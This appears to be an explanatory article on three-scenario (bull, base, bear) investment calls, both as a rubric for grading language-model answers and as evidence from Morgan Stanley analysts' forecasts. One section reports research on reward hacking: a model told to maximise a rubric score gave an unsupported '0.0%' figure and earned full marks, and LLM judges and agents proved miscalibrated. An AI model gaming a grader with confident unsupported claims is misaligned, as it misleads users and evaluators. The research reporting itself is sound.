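# Probability-weighted bull, base and bear scenarios as a rubric format for investment calls

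## What a three-scenario investment call is, and why a rubric would require one

A three-scenario investment call is advice about a share that describes a poor, a central and a good future for the company (the bear, base and bull cases), gives each a share price and a probability, and uses them to recommend buying, holding or selling. Morgan Stanley has had its analysts write in this form, and people now ask language models (the AI systems behind chatbots) for it too. A rubric, a list of criteria with points, can require the form, so that a model loses points if it leaves out a price or a probability. This is meant to make the model commit to a view and still be open about how unsure it is.

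Suppose someone asks two models whether to buy a share that costs $100 today. The first writes:

> The company has a strong brand and healthy revenue growth, but competition is increasing and the economic outlook remains uncertain. The shares could do well if demand holds up, though there are downside risks. Whether to buy depends on your goals and risk tolerance.

The second writes:

> I rate the share a hold. I see a 30% chance that the company loses its largest customer and the share falls to $55 within twelve months, a 50% chance that growth continues as it is and the share reaches $110, and a 20% chance that the new product succeeds and the share reaches $150. The probability-weighted average is $101.50, a return of 1.5%, which is too small to justify buying. My conviction is 30 out of 100, because a modest change in these odds would change my advice.

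A grader can check the first answer's remarks about brand and revenue but little else, since the answer allows for the share price either doubling or halving. With the second answer, the grader can immediately add up the probabilities, recalculate the average and see whether "hold" follows from it. A year later, the grader can compare the actual price with the three forecasts. One share proves little, since a 20% event should happen one time in five, but a few hundred such answers would show whether the scenarios the model called 20% likely happened about a fifth of the time.

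### The terms

A price target is the price an analyst expects a share to reach by a set date, usually about a year ahead. A recommendation is the analyst's advice to buy, hold or sell. Professional reports on companies normally include both, according to *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026), in which JPMorganChase researchers compared AI-written reports with those of human analysts.

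A scenario describes a possible future for the company and gives a share price for it, and its weight is the probability that the forecaster assigns to it. The three weights sum to 100%. The expected value is the sum of each price multiplied by its weight. Because it is an average, it need not equal the price in any scenario. For example, none of the second answer's scenarios ends at its expected value of $101.50. The conviction level is how strongly the writer holds the recommendation, expressed as a probability, a score or a position size.

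*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard arithmetic for a rubric. Each criterion has a number of points, negative if it describes something to avoid, and the judge marks it as met or not met. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria met, divided by the total of the positive points, and kept between 0 and 1. An invented rubric might give 3 points for three priced scenarios, 2 for weights that sum to 100%, 4 for a recommendation that follows from the expected value and 1 for a conviction level. The second answer above would score 10 out of 10 and the first would score 0. If the second answer recommended "buy" but was otherwise unchanged, it would still score 6 out of 10, although its advice would contradict its own numbers. Easy criteria can make up for a missed important one under any rubric that simply adds points.

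An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three LLM judges with three human analysts on yes-or-no criteria about financial reports. The majority verdicts of the two panels matched on about 90% of all 4,052 items. On the items where both panels were internally unanimous, their verdicts matched 98.67% of the time.

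In training, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The score is called the training reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes the common arrangement, in which the reward is the share of rubric points earned. How the rubric is written then matters more, because training can produce reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. No published experiment seems to have used the three-scenario format as a reward, so the evidence on how it would behave comes from related tasks.

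### A share at $100

Three hypothetical forecasters accept the second answer's three twelve-month prices for its share but assign them different probabilities. All three buy if the expected return is at least 8%, sell if it is below 0%, and hold otherwise. They reach the following results.

| Bear, $55 | Base, $110 | Bull, $150 | Expected value | Expected return | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
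| 30% | 50% | 20% | $101.50 | 1.5% | Hold |
| 25% | 50% | 25% | $106.25 | 6.25% | Hold |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | $111.00 | 11% | Buy |

The expected price in the first row is 0.30 × $55 + 0.50 × $110 + 0.20 × $150 = $101.50. The bull and bear prices are $95 apart, so each percentage point moved from bear to bull adds 95 cents. The first forecaster would need to move about 7 points to add the $6.50 needed to reach the rule's $108 buy threshold. Moving only 2 points the other way, to weights of 32/50/18, lowers the expected price to $99.60, which is a sell. At these prices and under this rule, telling a hold from a sell therefore requires telling a 30% chance from a 32% chance.

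Some of that fragility comes from the rule. Haque and colleagues use a symmetrical rule, with a buy when fair value is at least 10% above the current price and a sell when it is at least 10% below. All three rows keep their recommendations under that rule, but the first hold is no longer close to being a sell.

A forecaster who gave only the most likely price would report $110, a gain of 10% and a buy under either rule. With the first row's weights, that buy becomes a hold, because the bear case is more likely than the bull case and further from the base price. A single target omits this information, and Haque and colleagues found that AI-written reports tended to omit it too. In one pair of extracts, the human analyst values a share at $175 in the bear case and $266 in the bull case, while the AI report gives only a twelve-month target of $210. The AI systems in that comparison date from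 2025, and newer ones may do better. The human extract is also incomplete, because it gives no weights for its scenarios.

### Hedging and false certainty

Hedging means wording an answer so that no outcome could count against it. Many graders use a broader definition. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how steady LLM judges remain under pressure, includes a judge instruction that counts "opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty, or caveats" as hedging. The second invented answer hedges by that definition, because it gives a 30% chance of losing almost half the money. But the outcome can count against a forecaster who puts a 30% weight on $55, unlike one who says only that "there are risks on the downside."

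A recommendation can also be a hedge. Haque and colleagues exclude "hold" from their measure of directional accuracy because it predicts no direction, so a model that always advised holding would never be wrong by that measure. They add a second measure that penalizes a hold when the share moves more than 5% relative to the market.

The opposite failure is false certainty, or more confidence than the evidence supports. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers its models gave to factual questions. In finance, *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI agents build models to forecast returns and state the probability that each would beat a simple benchmark on later data. In one set of simulated samples, when agents running on the commercial model Sol concluded that they had found something, they gave it a 69% chance of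 success on average, but it succeeded 48% of the time. The figures were 66% and 35% for Terra, and 59% and 41% for Opus. The stated probabilities also added almost nothing to a plain yes or no in predicting which models would succeed. A rubric that only requires a probability could therefore collect numbers that add little information.

Existing graders encourage both failures, though which one depends on the grader. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which a language model had rated answers to questions about images, and found 1.48 times as many hedges in the preferred answers as in rejected ones of similar length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer, also favour vague statements more than people do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein,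 Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse when it tested five reward models on short factual and mathematical answers. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with "I'm not entirely sure" in front of it. When the correct answer carried that phrase, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The tasks differ enough that these results need not conflict, but a rubric author cannot assume the judge leans one way and correct for that alone.

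Correcting for only one failure is still common. *Beacon* (2025), a study of models that flatter their users, instructs its judge to treat a clear and confident stance as "always superior" to a cautious one and to punish phrases such as "it depends". In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) show that such an instruction can reward an unsupported answer. They gave a model a question that demanded one exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, along with documents that reported no prevention trials, and had it write a rubric. The rubric gave 15 points for using no hedging language and 20 for the figure 0.0%, on the reasoning that no trials meant no chance. A second model, told to score as high as it could, answered "0.0%" and received 100 out of 100. The honest reply, that the documents support no figure, received 36. This is a hand-picked example.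 Across 150 such tasks, between 8% and 26% of the rubrics were exploitable, depending on which model wrote them. On a harder subset, the count also varied considerably with the model that checked for violations.

A rubric that deducts points only for unsupported claims has the opposite flaw. The first invented answer at the start of this section makes hardly any claims, so it would lose hardly any points. Qin and colleagues guard against this with 48 control questions that do have firm answers, on which a refusal counts as a failure. They also found that one of their own checks was one-sided, because it had accepted a confident "no" about vitamin D and mortality as honest when the evidence was merely insufficient. Overconfidence is the harder failure to write criteria for, because a rubric can list what an answer should contain but can hardly list every way of being too sure, as *Reward Hacking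 in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional finance work, combines both demands in a single criterion for an actionable recommendation that "avoids unsupported assurance", but a generic recommendation still earns 2 of the 3 points.

The three-scenario format deals with both failures by giving uncertainty a place in the answer. A model can express doubt about the company by putting 30% on $55 without losing points, but it must still name the price, the odds and the action. Requiring numbers suits shares better than it suited the ivermectin question, where the rubric's demand for a number was half the problem. Every listed share has a current price and a record of past moves from which to form some view of the odds, and a weight expresses the forecaster's own belief, whereas the ivermectin question required a finding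 that the documents did not contain. Still, a model with no basis for a view will fill in three weights if the points require them, so the format needs to accept the answer that there is no case either for or against the share.

### The format in current use

At least one published prompt provides that way out by accepting "no edge" as a conclusion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, hosts it among other test prompts written by its users. The prompt requires nearly the whole format. The model must work out bear, base and bull prices for a company called Nexora Systems, assign probabilities that total exactly 100%, calculate the expected price and return, choose one of three verdicts and state its confidence from 0 to 100.

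Other instructions include only parts of a three-scenario call. The *bull-bear* instruction from Daloopa, a supplier of financial data, is in OpenAI's public collection of plugins. It has an AI agent build three scenarios from a company's segments upward and compare each with the current share price. It warns against defaulting to weights of 25/50/25 and calls for an honest assessment instead of "diplomatic equivocation", but it does not require a buy, hold or sell recommendation. An instruction from Anthropic's collection of financial tools, reproduced on skills.sh's *equity-research* page, requires a recommendation, a fair value range, a bull and a bear case, and a conviction level of high, medium or low, but no probabilities. Anthropic's *Earnings Preview* instruction calls for a table of three scenarios with the share's likely reaction to each, also without probabilities. In *Toward Expert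 Investment Teams* (2026), which describes a group of AI agents that trade shares, one agent's prompt requires a conviction score from 0 to 100 alongside its one-month recommendation.

These instructions show that people want answers in this form, but not that the answers are any good. The Nexora prompt shows how little the form can guarantee. It supplies the revenue and valuation multiple for each scenario, so anyone can calculate the prices. The bear case is $1.78 billion of revenue at a multiple of 3.0, plus $620 million of cash, less $410 million of debt, divided among 120 million shares, which comes to $46.25. The base case comes to $83.75 and the bull case to about $123. The share costs $42, so even the bear case is a gain of 10%, and a model could choose its three weights at random and still report an expected return of at least 10%.

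## What happened when human analysts had to give three scenarios

Morgan Stanley has required its stock analysts to publish bull, base and bear prices since 2007. Researchers can therefore compare thousands of reports in nearly the same format with years of later share prices. The reports are better evidence about scenarios than about probability weights, because the bank appears not to have required probabilities.

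### What the bank asked for

The bank called its method the Risk-Reward framework. *Looking under the hood* (Bochkay and Joos, 2017) explains that each report had to give three values for the share over the following twelve months. The base case was the outcome the analyst thought most likely, equivalent to a traditional price target. The bull and bear cases gave the share's value if something important changed, such as demand for a main product, the competition, regulation or the wider economy. Analysts did not have to cover every possibility. The bank's internal guidance from 2007, quoted in *Understanding Analysts Forecasts* (Louth, Joos and colleagues, 2010), advised that in most cases "three scenarios are plenty".

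Weyns, Hurewitz and colleagues, who were among the people behind the framework, later explained the reasons for it in *Morgan Stanley's Risk-Reward Views* (2011). They complained that too many analysts tried to look expert by backing a one-sided argument with a single number and "table pounding". They argued that investors wanted a continuing discussion of what might happen to a company. They also wanted to supplement purely statistical risk models, which they considered opaque and backward-looking.

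Single price targets had a poor record too. Hashim and Strong's *Do formal risk assessments improve analysts' target price accuracy?* cites a study of 492,647 targets for US shares from 2000 to 2009. The average error was 45%, and only 64% of the shares reached their target at any time in the following year.

The bank began introducing the framework worldwide in 2007, according to a Harvard Business School case, *The Risk-Reward Framework at Morgan Stanley Research*. Since 2008, it has been the basis for recommendations on every share the bank's analysts cover, according to Weyns and colleagues. The Harvard case, as quoted by Hashim and Strong, also includes the claim that the framework would reduce errors by making analysts "think more carefully" and "critique their analysis more deeply". It is harder to test that claim than to test whether the three prices were informative.

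### Prices without probabilities

Under the 2007 guidance, analysts were supposed to think in probabilities, but the descriptions of what they had to publish list only prices. The bank's records also suggest that analysts didn't have to publish probabilities. Louth and colleagues, two of whom worked at Morgan Stanley, used its 2007 records for Asia outside Japan, covering 1,355 sets of forecasts by 102 analysts. Each record contained the three prices, the publication date and how long the report stayed in force, and some also described events that could lead to the bull or bear price.

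Louth and colleagues had no probabilities to work with, so they estimated them from how often analysts replaced their reports, assuming that a new report meant something important had happened. They concluded that analysts distinguished good surprises from bad ones mainly by giving them different odds, as the guidance advised. But they inferred those odds from a statistical model that started from the same rate of good and bad surprises within each country or sector, so the result is weak evidence of what any analyst believed.

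According to Bochkay and Joos, analysts could also show conviction by narrowing the range between the bull and bear prices, or by moving the base price toward whichever of the two they thought more likely. Readers would have trouble interpreting either signal. A narrow range, for example, might mean that the company is stable or that the analyst is unusually confident. Morgan Stanley also has a separate label for conviction. Its *Top Pick* methodology defines the label as an analyst's "high conviction idea" among the shares they cover, but analysts do not have to name one.

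Where the bank's researchers do publish probabilities for future share prices, they can derive them from option prices. An option's value depends on where the share price ends up, so option prices show what traders will pay for exposure to each range of outcomes. If a contract that pays $1 when the share finishes in a certain range costs 10 cents, the implied probability of that range is about 10%. Morgan Stanley's *How Options Implied Probabilities Are Calculated*, an undated note, explains that this assumes investors dislike losing money no more than they like gaining it. Most investors dislike losses more and will pay extra to protect against them, so the method tends to overstate the chance of a crash. It also works only for shares whose options trade often enough.

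Hashim and Strong found that some analysts' reports gave each scenario a probability and used the expected value as the price target, while others gave only a base case and no probabilities. The probabilities matter because the same three prices can support a hold or a buy, as they did for the invented share at $55, $110 and $150. A Morgan Stanley analyst who published only those prices would have left the reader to guess how likely each was.

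### Wider ranges went with larger errors

Bochkay and Joos measure the spread by dividing the difference between the bull and bear prices by the midpoint of the two. For the invented share, that is $95 divided by $102.50, or 0.93. The average in their sample of 4,336 reports on US companies was 0.69, or about $66 to $134 around a midpoint of $100.

Joos, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2016), in *Can analysts assess fundamental risk and valuation uncertainty?*, tested whether the spread between the bull and bear valuations was informative. They used forecasts that Morgan Stanley's US analysts published from 2007 to 2010. Wider spreads went with larger valuation errors, whether the share did better or worse than expected, and with larger changes in the company's underlying business over the following year. The analysts could apparently tell, at least roughly, which companies were hard to value.

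The base-case forecasts had large errors. In Bochkay and Joos's sample, which covers the same bank from 2007 to 2012, the average base case implied a gain of 15.5%. The share's actual return over the next year differed from the base-case return by an average of 35 percentage points and a median of 26. Joos and colleagues had found slightly larger errors in their earlier sample. When the typical error is larger than the predicted gain, the price target alone gives an investor very little idea of what to expect.

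A link between spread and error does not show that the ranges were the right width. Suppose an analyst gives a range of 10% either side of the base price for stable companies and 20% for risky ones, and the share prices end up 30% and 60% away from their base prices. Wider ranges go with larger errors, as Joos and colleagues found, yet every share price is outside its range. Bochkay and Joos call a stronger link between spread and error better "calibration", but calibration usually means that events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, which nobody can check for probabilities the analysts did not state.

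It is also unclear how much of the information came from the analysts' own judgement. Bochkay and Joos found wider spreads for companies that were small, heavily indebted or losing money, and for shares that moved more than the market, all of which anyone can look up. A simple formula based on past price swings would also give risky companies wider ranges, so that formula is the fair benchmark for an analyst or a language model.

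The spread became a better predictor after the financial crisis. Joos and colleagues suggest that the crisis made analysts more aware of how much each company depended on the wider economy. In a summary for his business school, INSEAD Knowledge's *Thinking in Scenarios Improves Forecasts*, Joos adds that analysts began to give this exposure more weight when setting their ranges, and less to factors that had made them optimistic. That may well be right, but the format was new in 2007, so by 2010 the analysts also had three years' practice with it. Data from those years cannot easily separate the effects of practice and the crisis.

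### How the ranges responded to news

Bochkay and Joos also examined what made analysts widen or narrow their ranges. They matched each report with an earnings call, the quarterly call in which managers present results and take questions. The reports came from 125 analysts and covered 624 companies. About three-quarters of the reports appeared within two days of the call.

For each call, they measured the earnings surprise, which is the gap between the company's profit per share and what analysts had forecast. They also measured the call's tone by subtracting the number of negative words from the number of positive ones and dividing by the total number of words.

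Spreads were wider when surprises were large, even if the news was good. This makes sense, since people did not understand a company well if it earned far more than they expected. Spreads were narrower after calls with a more positive tone, averaging 0.62 after the most positive third of calls and 0.76 after the most negative third. The relationship between tone and spread remained when Bochkay and Joos controlled for the company's size, debt and past volatility, and for differences between analysts. It came from strong language such as "terrible" or "amazing"; milder words had no detectable effect.

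The average spread was 0.77 in recessions and 0.66 at other times. Analysts also responded more to tone during recessions, but no more than usual to earnings surprises.

Managers choose their words, so an analyst who narrows the range because the chief executive sounds cheerful may be misled. Bochkay and Joos tested this by tracing the path from tone to spread to later valuation errors. Calls with a negative tone led to wider spreads, and wider spreads preceded larger errors, so the analysts do seem to have picked up real information about risk. The evidence was strong for turbulent periods but marginal for calm ones, when the link from tone to spread was only about a third as strong. These figures come from the 2017 draft. The study appeared in a journal in 2021 under a new title, *Macroeconomic Uncertainty and Quantitative versus Qualitative Inputs to Analyst Risk Forecasts*.

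### Optimism within the range

Three prices also show where the price target sits within the analyst's own range. Researchers call this position the tilt, which is the distance from the bear price to the base price divided by the distance from the bear price to the bull price. A tilt of 0.5 puts the base price in the middle, and a tilt near 1 puts it close to the bull price. The invented share has a tilt of $55 divided by $95, or 0.58. The average in Bochkay and Joos's sample was 0.55.

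Piotroski and Joos (2015), in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, found that when an analyst expected a share to rise, a base price closer to the bull case was followed by lower returns and a share price that fell further short of the target. This tilt added information beyond the size of the predicted gain, so two targets that implied the same return could deserve different amounts of trust. When the analyst expected the share to fall, tilt had no predictive power.

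Among analysts who expected a gain, those who moved the base price toward the bull case tended to be less accurate, even though the bank's guidance accepted this as a way to express conviction.

Unbiased analysts could have produced this result. Suppose an analyst sees a 25% chance of $55, a 50% chance of $130 and a 25% chance of $150, and is right. The tilt is 0.79. The expected value is $116.25, so the share will on average finish $13.75 below the base price, even though the base price was the most likely outcome. If the base price were $102.50, in the middle of the range, the expected value would equal it and there would be no average shortfall. An analyst who honestly reports the most likely price will therefore seem too optimistic whenever the price has more room to fall than to rise.

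In 2015 Piotroski and Joos could not tell which explanation was right. The published version, *The best of all possible worlds* (Joos and Piotroski, 2017), concludes that tilt mainly reflects optimism. But an alternative abstract of the 2016 study, in Harvard's repository, reports that lopsided scenarios predicted lopsided errors, as they should if analysts had correctly seen more danger on one side. In that version, Joos and colleagues also found no link between the lopsidedness and later changes in the business, and concluded that the valuations reflected a mixture of real risk and other influences. If analysts stated the weights, readers could compare the base price with the expected value, which would help to settle such questions.

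Analysts were still too optimistic when they wrote down a bear case. INSEAD Knowledge reports that their base cases remained too high throughout the 2007–2010 study, including after the crisis. The Asian forecasts from 2007 show similar optimism. Louth and colleagues estimated that the analysts expected good surprises to be larger than bad ones in almost every sector, and concluded that the analysts foresaw "a distinct lack of large negative jumps". Many of those forecasts extended into 2008, when share prices across the region collapsed. Including a bear case in each report did not ensure that it was severe enough.

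### Whether the format improved the forecasts

In a summary for INSEAD, Joos goes further than the 2016 study and credits scenarios with making forecasts more accurate and less biased. The study was not set up to show this, because every analyst in it had to use the format and there was no comparison group without scenarios. Joos also acknowledges in the summary that the base cases remained optimistic.

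Hashim and Strong came closer to a real test. They collected reports on US companies from 2008 and 2009, some with bull and bear prices and some without. They matched reports that were similar in other respects, and used changes over time to control for lasting differences between companies and between analysts. They estimate that price-target errors would have been 23.7% larger without the bull and bear analysis.

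That is a large effect. Targets accompanied by bull and bear cases were more accurate, although there was good reason to expect the opposite. Hashim and Strong point out that an analyst with a weak or biased target might add the two cases in order to say later that the price had stayed within the range. Analysts did add them more often when business ties gave them a motive to please the company, and when the company was young, small, indebted or unprofitable, which makes forecasting harder.

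But these analysts chose whether to include scenarios. An analyst who spends an extra day on a company may, because of that extra work, both add bull and bear cases and produce a better price target. Matching cannot correct for extra effort that nobody measured. A rubric that requires scenarios in every answer is more like Morgan Stanley's rule than this voluntary choice, and could produce the three prices without the extra work.

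Morgan Stanley has reportedly also evaluated its own forecasts, about 70,000 scenario forecasts over ten years. The account comes from *Capturing Alpha In Risk Rewards*, a blog post by Alpha Theory, which sells software for this kind of analysis and so has an interest in the result. The bank turned the forecasts into buy and sell signals using the downside, the tilt and the degree of uncertainty. A signal counted as right if the share beat the market after a buy signal or trailed it after a sell signal, and the success rate was in the mid-50s percent before trading costs. If the account is accurate, the scenarios contained some useful information about returns. However, the signals came from a formula that the bank applied to the analysts' prices, so the success rate doesn't measure the quality of the analysts' own recommendations.

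Morgan Stanley has kept using the scenarios to choose shares. Its *Vintage Values 2024* (2024) is a list of shares to hold for a year, and the selection committee paid particular attention to how the analysts' bull and bear values were skewed. The list also drew on the analysts' top recommendations and a statistical score for each company's quality, so its performance would not show how much the scenarios contributed.

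All of this evidence comes from professionals who were paid to follow particular companies and were named on their reports. Hashim and Strong write that trading commissions, investment banking business and access to managers encourage analysts to be optimistic, while their reputation and place in analyst rankings encourage accuracy. A language model in training has none of these incentives. If its score depends only on whether three prices are present, a range of $90 to $110 scores the same as a range of $40 to $200. The analysts' ranges were informative because they were wider for companies that turned out to be harder to value. Testing whether a model's ranges are also informative would require repeating the 2016 comparison on a few hundred of its answers, with ranges calculated from past price swings as a benchmark.

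## Setting the scenarios and their probabilities

A forecaster can calculate an expected value from any three prices and weights, even arbitrary ones. For the result to mean something, the forecaster has to decide what to forecast, build each scenario from assumptions that could all be true together, and estimate a price for each one. Only then can the forecaster assign the weights and compare the expected value with the market price.

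### From drivers to prices

The forecaster first fixes a date and a quantity, such as the closing share price twelve months from now, adjusted for share splits and excluding dividends. Many valuation methods instead estimate what the share is worth today. If a share worth $100 today pays no dividend and investors require a return of 10% a year, its fair price in a year is $110. If the share also trades at $100 today, the $10 gain is only the return investors require and doesn't show that the share is underpriced.

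Next, the analyst chooses the drivers, the few facts that will decide the outcome. In *Probabilistic Approaches in Valuation*, a chapter of the textbook *Investment Valuation*, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran advises analysts to build scenarios around the two or three most critical factors. Using more factors creates more scenarios, which makes each one harder to estimate and to distinguish from the others.

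Damodaran's example is the American bank Wells Fargo in early 2009, just after the banking crisis. The scenarios depend on how fast the crisis would fade and how much extra capital regulators would make banks hold. Both affect the bank's return on equity (its profit as a share of the shareholders' capital) and its cost of equity (the return investors require for owning the shares). Damodaran assumes that the bank grows 3% a year forever. Its value is its $47.6 billion of capital, multiplied by the return on equity minus 3% and divided by the cost of equity minus 3%. In the slow-recovery scenario, the return on equity is 15% and the cost of equity is 10%, so the bank is worth $47.6 billion × 12% ÷ 7%, or $81.6 billion.

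| Scenario | Return on equity | Cost of equity | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 18.91% | 9% | $126.3 billion | 10% |
| Slow recovery, stricter rules | 15% | 10% | $81.6 billion | 60% |
| Long crisis, drastic rules | 12% | 11% | $53.6 billion | 30% |

The assumptions in each row have to be compatible. Damodaran warns against making a best case by setting every input to its best value, because a company may have to cut its prices, and so its profit margin, to grow quickly. The best case should be the most valuable combination of inputs that could actually happen. If three unrelated inputs each have a 10% chance of turning out very badly, all three will do so only once in a thousand times, so 25% is far too high a weight for a bear case that assumes all three. Inputs that tend to move together, such as high interest rates and slow economic growth, belong in the same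 scenario.

With these weights, the expected value is $77.7 billion, about 17% more than the stock market's $66.6 billion valuation of the bank. The bank therefore looked undervalued, though Damodaran cautions that the result is sensitive to the weights. If the quick recovery keeps its 10%, the long crisis needs a weight of 69% instead of 30% to bring the expected value down to the market's figure. A forecaster who disagrees with the market this much should be able to explain why. If they can't, one of the inputs is probably wrong. Adjusting the weights until the disagreement disappears would be no better, because the forecast would then only repeat the market price.

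### What a scenario stands for

The 30% on the long crisis could mean several things, depending on what the scenario stands for.

A scenario can be a coherent story. Read literally, the long crisis is a future in which the return on equity is exactly 12% and the cost of equity exactly 11%, which has a practically zero chance of happening. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true. Business strategists use scenarios in this sense, as "plausible future narratives" that make managers consider views other than the official one, and they value even very improbable ones. But three exact stories leave out nearly everything that could happen, so their probabilities cannot add up to 100%. Damodaran concludes that nobody can calculate an expected value from incomplete scenarios.

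A scenario can also be a percentile of the possible prices. The share has a 10% chance of finishing below the 10th percentile, and is equally likely to finish above or below the 50th percentile, or median. If the bear case is the 10th percentile, its weight is only used to calculate the average and isn't the chance of any event.

Finally, a scenario can stand for a range of outcomes, such as every future that resembles the long crisis more than the slow recovery. Its weight is then the probability that the outcome falls in that range, and its price should be the average price within it. The three ranges meet at their edges and together cover every outcome, so their weights sum to 100%.

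A bear case of $64 with a weight of 30% can mean different things. If $64 is a percentile, then under one common rule the share has a 10% chance of finishing below it. If the case represents a range, the share has a 30% chance of landing in a region where the average price is $64. If the case is an exact story, the weight has no sensible interpretation. When a rubric requires "a bear price and its probability" without specifying which meaning applies, nobody can compare or check the resulting numbers.

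Ranges suit companies that face identifiable events, because the forecaster can use the weights to express a view of each event. The forecaster should state each range's boundaries so that readers can later tell which scenario occurred. Percentiles are more natural when the price could end up almost anywhere and no single event matters most. With percentiles, the weights are the same for every company, and the forecaster expresses an opinion only through the three prices.

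### Three-point rules

Decision analysts have studied how to replace a full probability distribution with three points. Bickel, Lake and Lehman (2011) trace the history of the main rules in *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean*. In 1965, the statisticians Egon Pearson and John Tukey published a rule for estimating the mean in *Approximate means and standard deviations based on distances between percentage points of frequency curves*. It gives weights of 18.5%, 63% and 18.5% to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. In a 1972 internal memo, Roy Swanson of the oil company Exxon proposed weights of 30%, 40% and 30% for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles to estimate the average size of oil and gas reserves. In *Swanson's 30-40-30 rule*, Hurst, Brown and Swanson (2000) recommend Swanson's weights for only modestly skewed distributions.

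Both rules began as formulas for the mean alone. *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (Keefer and Bodily, 1983) proposed treating each rule as a complete set of three outcomes with probabilities, which is how a three-scenario call would use them. It named the first rule the extended Pearson-Tukey approximation.

Because the bell curve is symmetrical, any equal weights on the two outer points give the right mean, but the choice of weight affects the variance (the average squared distance from the mean). On a bell curve with a variance of 1, the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 units from the centre, so Swanson's rule gives a variance of 2 × 0.30 × 1.28², or about 0.98. The 5th and 95th percentiles lie 1.645 units from the centre, so the Pearson-Tukey weights give 2 × 0.185 × 1.645², or 1.00. Weights of 25/50/25 on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles give only 0.82.

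The 25/50/25 weights come from treating each scenario as a range of outcomes. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute divided a bell curve into its lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter, and found that the averages of the three parts fell almost exactly on the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Replacing each range with a single point makes the variance too low. According to Bickel and colleagues, the consultants who described this shortcut in a 1990 textbook recommended it only for the early stages of an analysis, but many users have forgotten that advice.

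Keefer and Bodily tested the rules on 78 curves of different shapes, using the exact percentiles for each. Pearson-Tukey had an average error of 0.02% for the mean and 0.46% for the variance, compared with 0.05% and 2.7% for Swanson's rule. A popular project-planning formula adds the lowest possible value, the highest possible value and four times the most likely value, then divides by six. Its average error for the mean was 42%. Bull and bear cases that describe the best and worst imaginable prices are therefore a poor basis for an average, even if the forecaster knows those extremes perfectly.

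### A skewed example

Share returns are not symmetrical, because a share can gain more than 100% but cannot lose more than that. A common model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve, so the price is as likely to double as to halve. Suppose a share's price in a year has a median of $100 and a volatility of 35%, meaning that the logarithm of the price has a standard deviation of 0.35.

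The 90th percentile is $100 × e^(1.2816 × 0.35), or about $157. The 10th percentile, with a minus sign in the exponent, is about $64. The bull price is $57 above the median and the bear price $36 below it. The true mean is $100 × e^(0.35² ÷ 2), or about $106.3. The table compares this mean with the results of the three rules and of a symmetrical range.

| Method | Prices | Weights | Mean | Standard deviation |
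|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | all | – | $106.3 | $38.4 |
| Pearson-Tukey | $56, $100, $178 | 18.5/63/18.5 | $106.3 | $37.9 |
| Swanson | $64, $100, $157 | 30/40/30 | $106.1 | $36.3 |
| 25/50/25 | $64, $100, $157 | 25/50/25 | $105.1 | $33.2 |
| Symmetrical range | $60, $100, $140 | 30/40/30 | $100.0 | $31.0 |

The choice of weights changes the mean by about $1, whereas drawing the range symmetrically around $100 lowers it by $6. A forecaster who writes "plus or minus 40%" out of habit therefore makes a larger error than one who picks a slightly worse weighting rule.

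The rules require the median as the base price, but many analysts, including Morgan Stanley's, define the base case as the most likely outcome. In this example the most likely price is about $88, lower than the median and mean because the long tail of high prices pulls both upward. Using $88 as the base price in Swanson's rule would lower the result from $106.1 to $101.5.

In the lognormal model, setting the median at today's share price of $100 produces an expected gain of 6.3% from volatility alone. At a volatility of 50% the gain would be 13.3%, so riskier shares would automatically look like better purchases. The median therefore needs its own justification, and for a very volatile share it may well be below today's price.

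### Where three points fail

The rules become less accurate as the skew grows. In *Swanson's rule of thumb*, Cook (2022) found that Swanson's rule works well for a family of mildly skewed curves, but that the lognormal shows how much it depends on small skewness. Keefer and Bodily report that at a volatility of 100%, which might suit a very small company, Swanson's rule underestimates the mean by 5% and the variance by 60%. Pearson-Tukey underestimates them by 1.5% and 37%. Bickel and colleagues call direct use of Swanson's rule on lognormal quantities an "unacceptable professional practice". They recommend applying the rule to the logarithms of the prices and converting the result back, which removes nearly all of the error. For the share with 35% volatility, using Swanson's rule directly gives an error of only 0.2% in the mean, but the variance is still 11% too low.

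A second failure, which matters more for investment calls, occurs when most of the probability is at the two ends of the curve. *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions* (Hammond and Bickel, 2013) tested the rules on about 2,800 shapes and found Pearson-Tukey the best general shortcut, but none of the rules worked reliably for curves like these. A company waiting for the result of a drug trial is an example. Suppose its share will be worth $150 if the trial succeeds, which has a 60% chance, and $40 if it fails. The expected value is $106. But the 10th percentile is $40 and both the median and the 90th percentile are $150, so Swanson's rule gives $117 and Pearson-Tukey gives nearly $130. Here the forecaster should use the probabilities of the two events instead of a percentile rule.

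Three points also cannot show the chance of finishing above or below a particular price. The share with 35% volatility has about a 7% chance of finishing below $60, but Swanson's three points imply no chance of that because the lowest is $64. Bickel and colleagues warn that a rule can match the mean and variance and still get such probabilities wrong. An investor who would be ruined below $60 needs to ask for that probability separately.

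These tests all assumed that the forecaster knew the percentiles. In practice, people judge the 5th and 95th percentiles less accurately than the 10th and 90th. Keefer and Bodily accept this as a reason to prefer Swanson's rule despite its larger errors. The errors in the table above are far smaller than the typical 26-point miss in Morgan Stanley's base cases, so for most shares the forecaster's time is better spent estimating the prices than choosing between the two rules.

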